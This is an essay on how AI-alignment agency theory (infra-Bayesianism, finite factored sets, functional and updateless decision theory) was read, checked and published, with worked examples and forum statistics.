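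Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3, because the probability of heads could be that low. A bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.4, because the probability of heads could be as high as 0.6. The agent should therefore take a guaranteed 0.45 over either bet. A Bayesian would always prefer one of the bets, because for any single probability of heads, at least one of them is worth 0.5 or more.

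The agent could do better by tossing its own fair coin to choose between the bets, which gives an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever the other coin's probability. But this works only if nothing else in the environment can predict or interfere with the agent's coin. Appel and Kosoy didn't want to assume that, so their introduction considers only agents that don't randomise for themselves.

### Why updating needs more than a set

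Many people had already studied sets of probabilities under the name "imprecise probability". Much of the extra length in infra-Bayesianism comes from a problem with updating, which the introduction illustrates with a small game.

An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". It may be in either of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that is showing and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

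When the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. To decide what to do about heads, it can compare two plans before the toss:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side showing | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent should always say "tails". But if the coin shows heads and the agent updates in the obvious way, by forgetting the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The two answers then look equally good, so the agent has no reason left to follow the plan.

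It can avoid this by remembering how much each environment would have contributed from the other branch, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts back gives the same totals as in the table. So each member of the set needs a measure, which is like a probability distribution but doesn't have to add up to 1, and a constant for the expected reward in branches that didn't happen. Appel and Kosoy call this pair an a-measure. A suitable set of a-measures is an infradistribution, their replacement for a probability distribution.

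The theory also covers environments that react to predictions of what the agent will do. The agent considers one environment for each policy that a predictor might expect it to follow, and assumes it will receive an enormous reward, "Nirvana", if it ever departs from that policy. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it can ignore the environments in which the prediction is wrong. Appel later wrote that this "Nirvana trick" had first seemed like a strange hack but followed naturally once the mathematics was in its most elegant form.

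### Seven hours of reading

The sequence's contents page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists 24 posts, of which 15 are proof sections. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* topic page gives reading times and comment counts for many of them:

| Posts | Date | Minutes | Comments |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* | August 2020 | 14 | 62 |
| *Basic Inframeasure Theory* | August 2020 | 29 | 20 |
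| *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* | August 2020 | 39 | 7 |
| Five proof sections for these posts | August 2020 | 153 | 0 |
| *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* | December 2020 | 61 | 1 |
| *Inframeasures and Domain Theory* | March 2021 | 33 | 3 |
| *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* | April 2021 | 63 | 6 |
| *Infra-Miscellanea* | April 2022 | 21 | 0 |

The automatically estimated reading times total almost seven hours, not counting ten later proof sections and a post on topology that the topic page leaves out. Proofs take longer to read than ordinary prose, so the real time is higher. The introduction, which has no formal proofs, received more comments than all the other posts in the table combined. The five proof sections received none.

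Comment counts don't show how many people read the proofs. Readers could ask about a proof under the main post, and Appel and Kosoy also organised a group reading on Discord, where they answered questions. Someone may have checked a lemma there without posting about it on the forum.

Many of the public comments ask for explanation. A reader of one technical post couldn't tell where the definitions were leading and asked what an infra-Bayesian agent does when the true environment isn't among its hypotheses. Another had given up after four posts, then came back to *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* hoping for a summary and found it was enormous. A commenter on the introduction wanted a more polished text for a curriculum. A reviewer called the sequence their favourite work in agency theory from 2020 and added, "I say this without actually understanding it."

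Some questions did test the ideas. One reader worried that an agent planning for the worst case would become obsessed with remote disasters, such as a meteor that might kill it at any moment. Appel answered that an infra-Bayesian agent can still give ordinary probabilities to whole hypotheses. Suppose it gives 95% to a normal gambling game, where two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen. Both actions are worth 0 under the second hypothesis, so their totals are 0.57 and 0.38, and the agent ranks them as it would without the meteor. The reader replied that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, keep their value even if the meteor comes. Appel agreed that these would dominate if the agent had no probability estimate for the meteor, but with a 5% probability they would matter only if they gave up little value in the gambling game.

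At least one reader checked the mathematics line by line and reported, in a comment under one of the technical posts, that a proposition was false as stated because the authors had assumed a function was continuous when it isn't always. The commenter's counterexample uses the cube root, with a weight of 1,000 at the point 0.000001 and a weight of −1,000 at 0. The authors' measure of distance depends on how far weight has to move, so this arrangement has a size of only 0.001. But the cube root of 0.000001 is 0.01, so the weighted total of the cube roots is 10. With larger weights at points closer to 0, we can make the size as small as we like and the total as large as we like.

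The commenter noted that the function is still continuous on the combinations of measures and constants that the theory uses. Any negative weight there must come with a constant at least as large, which rules out the example. The same comment corrected two statements about the space of measures and a probable error in a later theorem. A careful referee would make the same kind of corrections, and they did not change the main results.

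### A broken proof that only its author reported

Appel found a more serious mistake. Kosoy and Appel's *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* (2020) extended the theory to more general spaces of outcomes, with 58 propositions whose proofs fill eight further posts. The paper relied on what Appel called the fundamental theorem of inframeasures, which connects two ways of describing the same beliefs, as a set of a-measures or as a function ψ that takes any reward function *f* and returns its worst-case value. The theorem gave conditions under which every such ψ comes from a set of a-measures. One condition is that a better reward function must not have a lower value.

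By April 2022 Appel had realised that the conditions were too weak. Let the outcomes be the numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on, and let ψ(*f*) be the limit inferior of *f*, which is roughly the lowest level that *f* keeps coming back to as the numbers grow. This ψ satisfies all the conditions, but it can't come from a set of a-measures:

1. Let *f*ₙ be a reward function that pays 0 for the outcomes up to *n* and 1 for every later one. Its limit inferior is 1, whatever *n* is.
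2. If ψ came from a set of a-measures, each of them would therefore have to give *f*ₙ a value of at least 1.
3. A measure has only a finite total weight, so the weight it puts on outcomes beyond *n* shrinks to nothing as *n* grows. The value of at least 1 must come from the constant instead.
4. Every constant is therefore at least 1, so a reward function that always pays 0 would have a value of at least 1. But its limit inferior is 0.

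The proof had failed because Appel used the wrong topology, meaning the wrong definition of when two reward functions are close. The repaired theorem also requires, roughly, that when reward functions decrease towards a limit, their values approach the limit's value. The original conditions are enough when the space of outcomes is compact, such as a finite set or the interval from 0 to 1, so the mistake didn't affect the simplest cases. Appel also replaced the measure of distance between infradistributions and declared the topology section of *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* obsolete.

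The faulty version had been public for about 16 months, and the post that relied on it had one comment. Checking the repair is even harder. Appel's corrected account is about 15 pages long. Its proofs take up another 115 pages, which Appel didn't post but offered to send to anyone who asked.

### Explaining the theory again

Other people soon tried to make infra-Bayesianism easier to read. Adam Shimi published *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, a 24-minute distillation, in January 2021. That March, Daniel Filan interviewed Kosoy about the sequence on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research (Filan 2021). He recommended the interview as context for the posts rather than a replacement for them. In April 2022 he interviewed Kosoy again, about a version of the theory for agents that are part of the physical world. Thomas Larsen and others also published explanations in 2022.

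Readers wanted explanations of infra-Bayesianism at least as much as they wanted the theory. In March 2022 the forum carried an advertisement for a job communicating infra-Bayesianism. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, shared the advertisement with a group of category theorists and explained that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could use. The advertisement has 130 karma points and a beginners' video series from that September has 140, while the introduction to the theory has 111.

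Two prizes also encouraged people to work on it. In September 2022 ALTER, an organisation that supports Kosoy's research programme, announced a prize and a fast route into research. In March 2023 John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and he announced the result six weeks later. Game theory is a natural choice because we can treat the worst case as the move of an opponent who wants the agent to do badly. A good translation would let game theorists recognise familiar results, but it wouldn't require anyone to check the original proofs.

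David Matolcsi came closer to reviewing the theory in February 2023, with *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* and a 31-minute technical companion that compared the theory's performance guarantees with those of classical learning theory. The review has 109 karma points, almost as many as the introduction, but the companion has 9. Two months later Matolcsi argued in another post that the theory leads naturally to a "monotonicity principle" and that this is a problem. A referee might well have raised such an objection, but objecting to a theory's assumptions is a different task from checking its lemmas.

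The most thorough rewriting is Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began in May 2025 with *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. Gelb first explains why an agent needs to cope with environments outside its hypotheses, then introduces ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and then generalises it. By December 2025 Gelb had added four proof sections, which together take about 24 minutes to read. They give newcomers a much shorter route to the results they cover, with proofs written by someone other than the original authors. But none of the four has any comments either.

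Appel and Kosoy now recommend Gelb's sequence in a note at the top of their introduction. They explain that their old sequence uses obsolete notation but contains some results that don't appear anywhere else. Anyone who needs those results still has to learn the old notation and can't check them against Gelb's proofs.

### What conference reviewers saw

Part of the theory has been peer reviewed. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) studied how quickly an agent can learn when its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue for the mathematics of machine learning. In *Linear Infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024), Kosoy had proved the first bounds of this kind for a simpler problem. Kosoy is now a senior editor of the Alignment Journal.

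The agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For a hypothesis M, its regret after T rounds is

T × (the best worst-case reward under M) − (the agent's expected total reward),

in whichever environment consistent with M makes this difference largest. In the coin example, an agent that knew the hypothesis could guarantee 0.45 per round, or 450 in 1,000 rounds. If regret grows in proportion to the square root of T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

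An agent that learns this way need not stay pessimistic. Suppose the coin always has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, and the agent's list includes both that exact hypothesis and the range from 0.3 to 0.6. Both hypotheses are true, but the exact one implies that betting on heads earns 0.6 per round on average. An agent with low regret on both must eventually earn about 0.6 per round.

The paper applies its general theory to problems divided into episodes, where the agent moves between a limited number of states. Tian and colleagues' earlier bound on regret grew as T^(2/3), where T is now the number of episodes. Appel and Kosoy reduced this to √T, so for a million episodes this part of the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, so it is better only when there are enough episodes. Appel and Kosoy left open whether any fast algorithm can achieve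 √T.

Acceptance is good evidence that specialists found the results new and plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone checked every proof. The paper fills 83 pages of the proceedings. When a reader commenting on *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, the forum post announcing the paper, asked for more exposition, the reply was that the first 13 pages explain all the results and "the rest is just proofs."

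The paper also represents beliefs more simply than the forum sequence does. It uses closed convex sets of ordinary probability distributions, without the constants for branches that didn't happen, the negative weights or the Nirvana trick. The reviewers therefore assessed the idea of worst-case choice and a new theory of learning based on it. Their approval doesn't cover the update rule, the decision theory or the 58 propositions of *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*.

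Researchers have nevertheless started to build on the forum posts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the 2020 introduction, *Basic Inframeasure Theory* and two of Gelb's posts. A successful agent would be evidence that the approach is useful, but it could perform well even if a theorem about a more general case were false.

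### Factors, histories and time

Finite factored sets had a different reception. Garrabrant wanted to work out which events come before others from the statistical relations between them. In a well-known method for this, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, we start with a list of variables and look for arrows between them that would explain the data. Garrabrant instead started with the set of possible outcomes and considered different ways of dividing it up.

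A *factor* divides the set of outcomes into groups. A collection of factors is a *factorisation* if choosing one group from each factor always picks out exactly one outcome. For example, two bits A and B have four possible outcomes: 00, 01, 10 and 11. One factor groups the outcomes by the value of A and another by the value of B. Choosing both values leaves exactly one outcome.

The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. Suppose the factors are two bits, A and B, and C is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Then the histories of A, B and C are {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common, so A is orthogonal to B but not to C. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so A and B both come before C.

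Orthogonality is stricter than independence. If A and B are independent fair bits and C is their XOR, then A and C are also independent, because C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A is. But this depends on the exact probabilities. If B is 1 with probability 0.9, then C is 1 with probability 0.9 when A is 0, but only 0.1 when A is 1. Two variables are orthogonal only if they are independent under every *factorised* distribution, meaning every distribution that makes the factors independent of each other.

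The same example shows how we might infer the order of variables in time. We can also factorise the four outcomes by A and C, or by B and C, because each variable is the exclusive-or of the other two. When both bits are fair, all three pairs are independent and we can't tell which variable came last. But if A is 1 with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.9, only A and B are independent of each other, so the natural conclusion is that C came later.

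### The fundamental theorem

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the paper version of Garrabrant's proofs, shows that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given the third under every factorised distribution. One direction is easy when there is no third variable. If two variables depend on separate factors and the factors are independent, the variables must be independent too. We can prove the converse with polynomials:

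1. Give each value of each factor a positive weight. The weight of an outcome is the product of the weights of its factor values, and the weight of an event is the sum of the weights of its outcomes. Write W(*x*) for the weight of the event X = *x*, W(*y*) for that of Y = *y*, W(*x*, *y*) for that of both together, and W for that of the whole set.
2. If X and Y are independent under every factorised distribution, then W(*x*) × W(*y*) = W(*x*, *y*) × W for all possible weights. The two sides must therefore be the same polynomial.
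3. W is a product with one term for each factor, and that term is the sum of the factor's weights. A sum of this kind can't be broken down further, so it must divide either W(*x*) or W(*y*).
4. If a factor's sum divides W(*x*), the factor makes no difference to whether X = *x*. So no factor can affect both X = *x* and Y = *y*. This is true for all values of *x* and *y*, so the histories of X and Y have no factor in common.

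The conditional version is harder because new information can make factors depend on each other. Once we know that C is 0, A and B must be equal, so we can no longer vary one without the other. Each then has the history {A, B}, and they are no longer orthogonal. Garrabrant defines a conditional history to include every factor linked in this way.

### Who read it, and who extended it?

Garrabrant (2021) introduced the theory in *Finite Factored Sets* with an edited talk, which the site's team curated. Six technical posts in the same sequence then give the details and proofs. According to LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* topic page, the talk takes 24 minutes to read and has 97 comments, while the six posts together take 43 minutes and have 21 comments. Two of those 21 are on *Polynomials and Probability*, the post that corresponds to the paper's proof of the fundamental theorem.

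Much of the discussion of the talk came from specialists, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. The AI Alignment Forum's *Finite Factored Sets* page shows 70 comments under the forum's own copy. People also questioned Garrabrant during the live event, and an annotated transcript includes their remarks, such as an anonymous question about whether the mathematics might fit reality poorly. Participants considered the theory seriously, but a talk is better suited to discussing what a definition is for than to checking every case of a proof.

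Garrabrant also presented the work to applied category theorists at the Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* summit and explained it in a June 2021 AXRP episode. Filan wrote up two worked examples of conditional orthogonality that July. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah offered a simpler interpretation and warned that Garrabrant might not agree with it. The most popular account is Magdalena Wache's *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, from December 2022, which has 189 points on LessWrong, compared with 157 for the original. Their Alignment Forum scores are 56 and 54.

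Researchers who tried to generalise the theorem had more reason to examine its proof. Garrabrant had left infinite sets for later, and they are harder to handle because a variable may have no smallest set of factors that determines it. One example is whether an infinite sequence of bits contains infinitely many 1s. We can ignore any finite number of bits and still answer the question from the rest, but we can't ignore all of them.

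Appel published a version for countably many factors in September 2021, less than four months after Garrabrant's talk. Matthias Mayer then took up the more general "measurable" spaces that probability theorists use. In October 2023, Mayer posted a counterexample in that setting and, three days later, a way to define history there. Mayer posted about the fundamental theorem for these spaces in November, and in July 2025 announced an arXiv preprint, *A Theory of Structural Independence*.

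Finite sets are a special case of measurable spaces, so a correct proof of Mayer's theorem would also confirm Garrabrant's, unless it assumes the finite result. Such a proof is better evidence than a high score or a popular summary, because someone with a reason to find the weak points worked on the same statement for years. None of the posts on LessWrong's topic page announces an error in the finite theorem. The evidence for Garrabrant's wider claims is weaker. Proving that orthogonality matches independence doesn't show that "before" in a factored set is what we ordinarily mean by time, or that the method can recover the order of events from real data.

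### Did length and notation keep readers away?

Appel and Kosoy warned in the introduction to their sequence that it had "the math textbook issue", because readers would have to absorb many new concepts that built on one another and couldn't finish it in one sitting. Many readers did give up, and Appel and Kosoy later accepted part of the criticism. When one reader complained about the definitions, Appel predicted that much of the formal overhead would disappear as the theory developed, and later believed that many of the posts could be explained better. Some of the difficulty arose because Appel and Kosoy were still working out how to express the mathematics when they published it.

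But the theory couldn't have been both short and correct. An agent that forgets the constants for other branches loses its reason to follow its own plans, and Appel's proof failed because of a topological detail that most readers would have skipped. A proof has to include such details, even if a popular explanation can omit them. Kosoy and Appel also developed the work into a refereed paper without a large audience on the forum.

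Finite factored sets suggest that length is only part of the explanation. Garrabrant's six technical posts take less time to read than *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* alone, but readers still commented mostly under the talk. A few experts were enough to check this work because at least one of them, Mayer, wanted to prove something that depended on understanding the original theorem. Appel, who wrote the more general parts of infra-Bayesianism, also made most of the public corrections to them.

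Appel tried to find more readers of that kind by turning the theory into exercises, so that people could rediscover the proofs. Appel needed someone to work through all the exercises to find out whether they were too hard, but received little feedback. The first part came out in September 2022, and the sequence's contents page doesn't list a second.

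## Why were so few results sent to journals?

Appel and Kosoy took part of infra-Bayesianism to a refereed conference, which few other agency theorists have done. We can estimate how rare this was in 2025 from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which lists the year's outputs by research agenda. It lists 18 outputs under the three agendas that are clearly within agency theory: agent foundations, Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, and tiling agents (the study of whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep its own design). The review gives titles and authors but no venues, so the table sorts the outputs by where they appeared.

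| Agenda | Forum or blog posts | Preprints and workshop papers | Refereed journals and conferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent foundations | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Tiling agents | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 2 |

The two refereed papers are Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds and "Off-switching not guaranteed", an article by the philosopher Sven Neth in *Philosophical Studies*.

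The count is approximate. It covers one year, some preprints may later appear in journals, and the lists give a total of 20 outputs but include only 18. Arb Research's reviewers weren't specialists and spent about two hours on each agenda. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, someone from the company AE Studio reported that the section on the company's work contained invented titles. The reviewers admit that they mostly find work on "things you can write a paper on already", so the real share of forum posts is probably higher. The table leaves out a fourth list, on natural abstractions, because it mixes agency theory with machine-learning papers by people outside the field.

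Most of the 11 posts were never candidates for a journal. They include a report on the Dovetail fellowship, LessWrong's topic page on infra-Bayesianism, the opening of Gelb's introduction to the theory, and several essays. Judging by their titles, only two present new technical results. If we count only those two and the seven papers, about two in nine pieces of technical work reached a refereed venue. That is still low for mathematics, but higher than the two in eighteen we get by counting all the posts.

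### The reasons researchers give

A common complaint is that no existing venue suits the work. The organisers of the new Alignment journal say that established journals are slow and conservative, and that their editors and referees often don't know the alignment literature or the problems behind it. In their view, machine-learning conferences are faster but favour short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding, and the reviewers are rushed. They consider workshops more welcoming, but say these don't give authors a formal publication to put on a CV.

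These organisers are starting a competing venue, so they have a reason to stress the faults of others. But the size of the field supports their point about referees. Arb Research estimates that the learning-theoretic agenda has the equivalent of three full-time researchers, and tiling agents between one and ten. An editor who received a paper on either subject would struggle to find a referee who knew the subject well and wasn't a colleague of the author.

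The complaint about conferences applies to only some of the work. A theorem about whether an agent would trust its successor doesn't improve any benchmark score. But NeurIPS accepted Turner's paper on power-seeking, and Appel and Kosoy could show reviewers at the Conference on Learning Theory that they had improved a known bound. Reviewers seem willing to accept agency theory when it answers a question they already ask.

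Speed matters more to people who expect advanced AI soon. If someone thinks AI will transform the world within five years, a paper that spends a year in review loses a fifth of the time in which it could help. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), an update on the publication of papers from the ILIAD conference, reports that the organisers had taken more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers. They called the delay silly, "Doubly so in a short-timeline world." Their experience also shows that slow reviewing isn't limited to universities.

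People outside universities also gain less from a journal article because they aren't seeking tenure. In *Seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski invited people to spend ten hours a week trying to prove theorems about tiling, mentioned having no funding for the project, and asked readers for support through Patreon, a site for small regular donations. Potential donors and collaborators were already reading the forum, as were the people Demski most wanted to persuade. *Coherent care*, a later essay on the same subject, began with thoughts of particular friends who still doubted the theory.

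Other work is unfinished, or belongs to no established discipline. Arb Research's list includes Alex Altair's essay "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science". A paper needs new theorems for a mathematics journal and usually needs data for a scientific one, but much of agency theory is an attempt to find the right definition. In another forum discussion, a researcher defending the field conceded that it was "not a cohesive field yet, nor is the existing work easily understandable".

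MIRI had a different reason for publishing less. In November 2018, weeks after the Alignment Forum launched, it announced that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. It worried that some might help others build powerful AI sooner, and it wanted its staff to spend their time doing research instead of explaining it. This policy can explain why some results never appeared, but not why results already on the forum didn't go on to journals. Garrabrant and Demski continued to post there while the policy was in force.

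### The case for arXiv

In August 2022 a contributor to the Alignment Forum proposed, as a compromise, that authors put their best posts on arXiv, the server where mathematicians and computer scientists share papers before or without peer review. The posts would appear in Google Scholar, collect citations, reach people who don't read the forum and establish who had an idea first. The contributor thought that most LessWrong posts didn't belong on arXiv, but that submitting a suitable one might take less than an hour.

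According to the replies, one person spent perhaps 20 hours writing an essay about why people work on agency theory, then turned it into a paper with a co-author. The first author logged 89 hours on the conversion and the co-author guessed at another 20 to 60, so it took at least five times as long as writing the essay. The co-author thought that the added text, figures and citations improved the work, but that the scholarly style and the struggle with LaTeX margins did not.

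Other contributors found that arXiv may refuse a post even after this effort. Its moderators rejected a popular post on interpretability that its author had simply printed as a PDF. After the author paid someone about $200 to typeset it properly, the moderators rejected it again without giving a reason. They also rejected a PDF of a long series on brain-like AI, which its author then put on another server. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv had never had a problem and usually needed less than 15 minutes to submit one. Much of the difference may be that the mathematician was used to writing papers in the expected form.

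The same discussion gives some idea of what authors lose by staying on the forum. Garrabrant had written a post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. A colleague pushed to turn it into a paper, which took several people about a hundred more hours in total. The paper received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more by August 2022. Posting on arXiv doesn't guarantee citations, though, and the colleague's two later papers had none recorded yet. A former research consultant who had prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies reported almost always leaving out anything that Google Scholar and similar databases didn't index, so even good work that existed only on a forum would rarely have reached those readers through the summaries.

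One sceptic replied that people who search for a topic in AI safety find LessWrong and the Alignment Forum first anyway. That is probably true for anyone who knows the field's vocabulary, but not for a philosopher working on the same problem under another name.

### Sloppy, or only unfamiliar?

Many academics would say that the work stayed out of journals because it wasn't good enough. According to the ILIAD organisers, academics complain that alignment researchers are careless, reinvent known ideas, neglect earlier literature and fail to answer the strongest objections. Alignment researchers, they said, complain that academics are slow, too attached to credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers saw substantial truth in both sets of complaints.

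LessWrong users and academic philosophers seem to have developed some of the same ideas in decision theory independently. In an early LessWrong discussion, a commenter told another user that the philosopher Justin Fisher seemed to have reached many of the same conclusions, and added that finding Fisher's paper had taken about 15 minutes. Years later, another discussion compared updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, with "cohesive decision theory", which the philosopher Christopher Meacham set out in *Philosophical Studies* in 2010. One participant called Meacham's theory "basically original UDT". Another replied that Meacham's theory didn't treat the agent as an algorithm, but agreed that it was close to variants the forum already discussed.

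For years, two groups developed similar theories without using each other's objections and examples. Neither could have copied much from the other, given the dates, but a referee would probably have spotted the overlap.

In a forum debate about academic publishing, one researcher argued that it is easy to believe you are making real progress on work that reviewers would have "quickly demolished" as a duplicate or as half thought out. The opposing argument was that blog posts take "absurdly less time" and that most conference papers don't find many readers either. I think both arguments are right, but about different posts. Skipping the literature does little harm to a quick note that tests an idea, but it can do a lot to a theory that others will spend years on.

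### One theory, two submissions

Functional decision theory is the best-documented case of a theory from this community going through academic peer review. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presented it as a rival to the two standard theories. Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best results. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken. Functional decision theory recommends the output of your decision procedure that would lead to the best results, counting its effects wherever something runs or predicts that procedure.

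Functional and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 99% of the time offers you two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so causal decision theorists take both, which gives them $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. But people who take both average $11,000, while people who take only the opaque box average $990,000. Functional decision theorists take only the opaque box, because the prediction depends on the same procedure they are now using to choose.

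The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reports recommending that they be allowed to resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz doesn't normally publish referee reports but made an exception, partly to explain why the theory has trouble winning over academic philosophers. Schwarz also thought the theory was incorrect, but treated that as a separate question. Schwarz's citations include work by Fisher and Meacham and an article by Wolfgang Spohn arguing that causal decision theorists should take one box.

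Functional decision theory did reach a leading journal, through a paper co-written by the academic philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) runs to 30 pages in *The Journal of Philosophy*. It opens with counterexamples to both standard theories, including a case where the best action is one that causal decision theorists would reject as worse whatever the state of the world, and then offers functional decision theory as a way to handle them.

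The two papers show that editors could be willing to consider a theory from outside the universities when someone presented it as an answer to a dispute philosophers were already having. Two cases are too few to tell whether the co-author, the argument or luck with referees made the difference.

Publication didn't settle much. In 2019, before the article appeared, the philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong, so an outside expert did eventually come to the forum. He observed that many people in the LessWrong community took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it in public. He discussed the 2017 preprint so that readers would have a clear target. A preprint is useful for that because arXiv dates and keeps each version. Yudkowsky and Soares revised theirs in May 2018, and anyone quoting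 it can specify the version.

### Sixteen years from a proposal to a proof

Updateless decision theory had a much slower start. According to the forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* page, Dai invented it and first described it in the LessWrong post "Towards a New Decision Theory". Agents that follow it choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about their situation.

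Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you know the coin landed heads, paying only loses you $10, so under both standard theories you should refuse. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

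One of the main attractions of updateless decision theory (UDT) was reflective consistency, meaning that an agent that already does whatever it would have committed to should have no reason to rewrite itself. But nobody had published a proof that UDT has this property, and *In defense of open minded UDT* still reported that no such theorem was known.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) wrote in *Understanding Trust* that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a theorem of this kind for updateless decision theory, and they set out to fill that gap. They called the paper's contents "mathematical sketches". The paper, dated 11 March 2025, names no journal or conference. It was probably one of the nine workshop papers in the first *Proceedings of ILIAD*. The organisers assigned reviews at random to other submitters, who were often reviewing outside their expertise.

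The simplest theorem concerns the version of the theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation:

1. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, construct a second policy that looks the same from outside but only pretends to rewrite itself, and then behaves as the rewritten agent would.
2. Assume that the world is fair, in the sense that an agent's rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks.
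3. The two policies then have the same expected value, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues found the three-line proof unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every decision in advance, so there is no later self for the agent to trust. A realistic agent has to work out some of its decisions as they arise.

Dai's original version chooses one action at a time, which can leave an agent with a worse combination of actions. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability *q*, green is worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*). It will then press red whenever *q* is below one third, even though pressing green twice would win more,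 so it has a good reason to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues therefore added an assumption that rules out such traps. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in it must look at least as good as the agent's own action. Suppose the agent strictly prefers an action that rewrites itself. By fairness, the policy of only pretending to do so is equally good overall, so its action must look at least as good, which contradicts the strict preference. The researchers called the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it more or less amounts to assuming that the agent is right to trust itself, and went on to look for weaker assumptions.

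These arguments are short enough for a seminar, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why they took until 2025. It was harder to state what counts as a fair problem. A referee of a 2010 paper on the theory would probably have asked for a proof of reflective consistency, or at least for the assumptions behind the claim. On the forum, people could discuss and extend the theory for years without having to write down those assumptions.

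### Universal AI and the people who might have cited it

Work on universal AI, the theory of idealised agents that consider every computable environment, has had closer links with universities. One of its problems is how such agents can reason about each other, since an agent of this kind is usually too complex to appear in its own list of possible environments. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids this problem by answering questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers at random with equal odds, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong.

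Jan Leike and two MIRI researchers, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, applied reflective oracles to this problem in a 2016 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a refereed venue. Cole Wyeth and colleagues extended that work in a 2025 preprint, which is listed in the table above. Meanwhile, a separate team interested in how several learning agents interact was developing its own theory, presented in *Embedded universal predictive intelligence*. In the forum discussion of that work, a team member said its influences included Demski and Garrabrant, game theory from the 1990s and Leike's work on reflective oracles. The team hadn't known about the preprint by Wyeth and colleagues.

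Forum work by Demski and Garrabrant reached this team without a journal's help. The team did miss a formal paper, but it had done most of its own work before that paper appeared, so timing explains the gap better than the choice of venue. Outsiders can find a theory through a well-known forum sequence as well as through a journal. The forum seems to have served its most famous work well in reaching them, but it is unclear how much lesser-known posts have lost by not appearing in journals.

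### Which of these are good reasons?

Slow review is a good reason to post a result before submitting it, but not to skip submission, because most mathematics journals let authors share a preprint first, and readers can use the result while referees work on it. The belief that advanced AI is near is a separate reason not to submit, because it makes the author's time more valuable. A hundred hours of rewriting is two and a half weeks of full-time work, which could easily be wasted on an exploratory essay. It would often be worth the time for a lemma that other proofs depend on, given that Wentworth and Lorell had planned to change their theory's main definition because of a false lemma.

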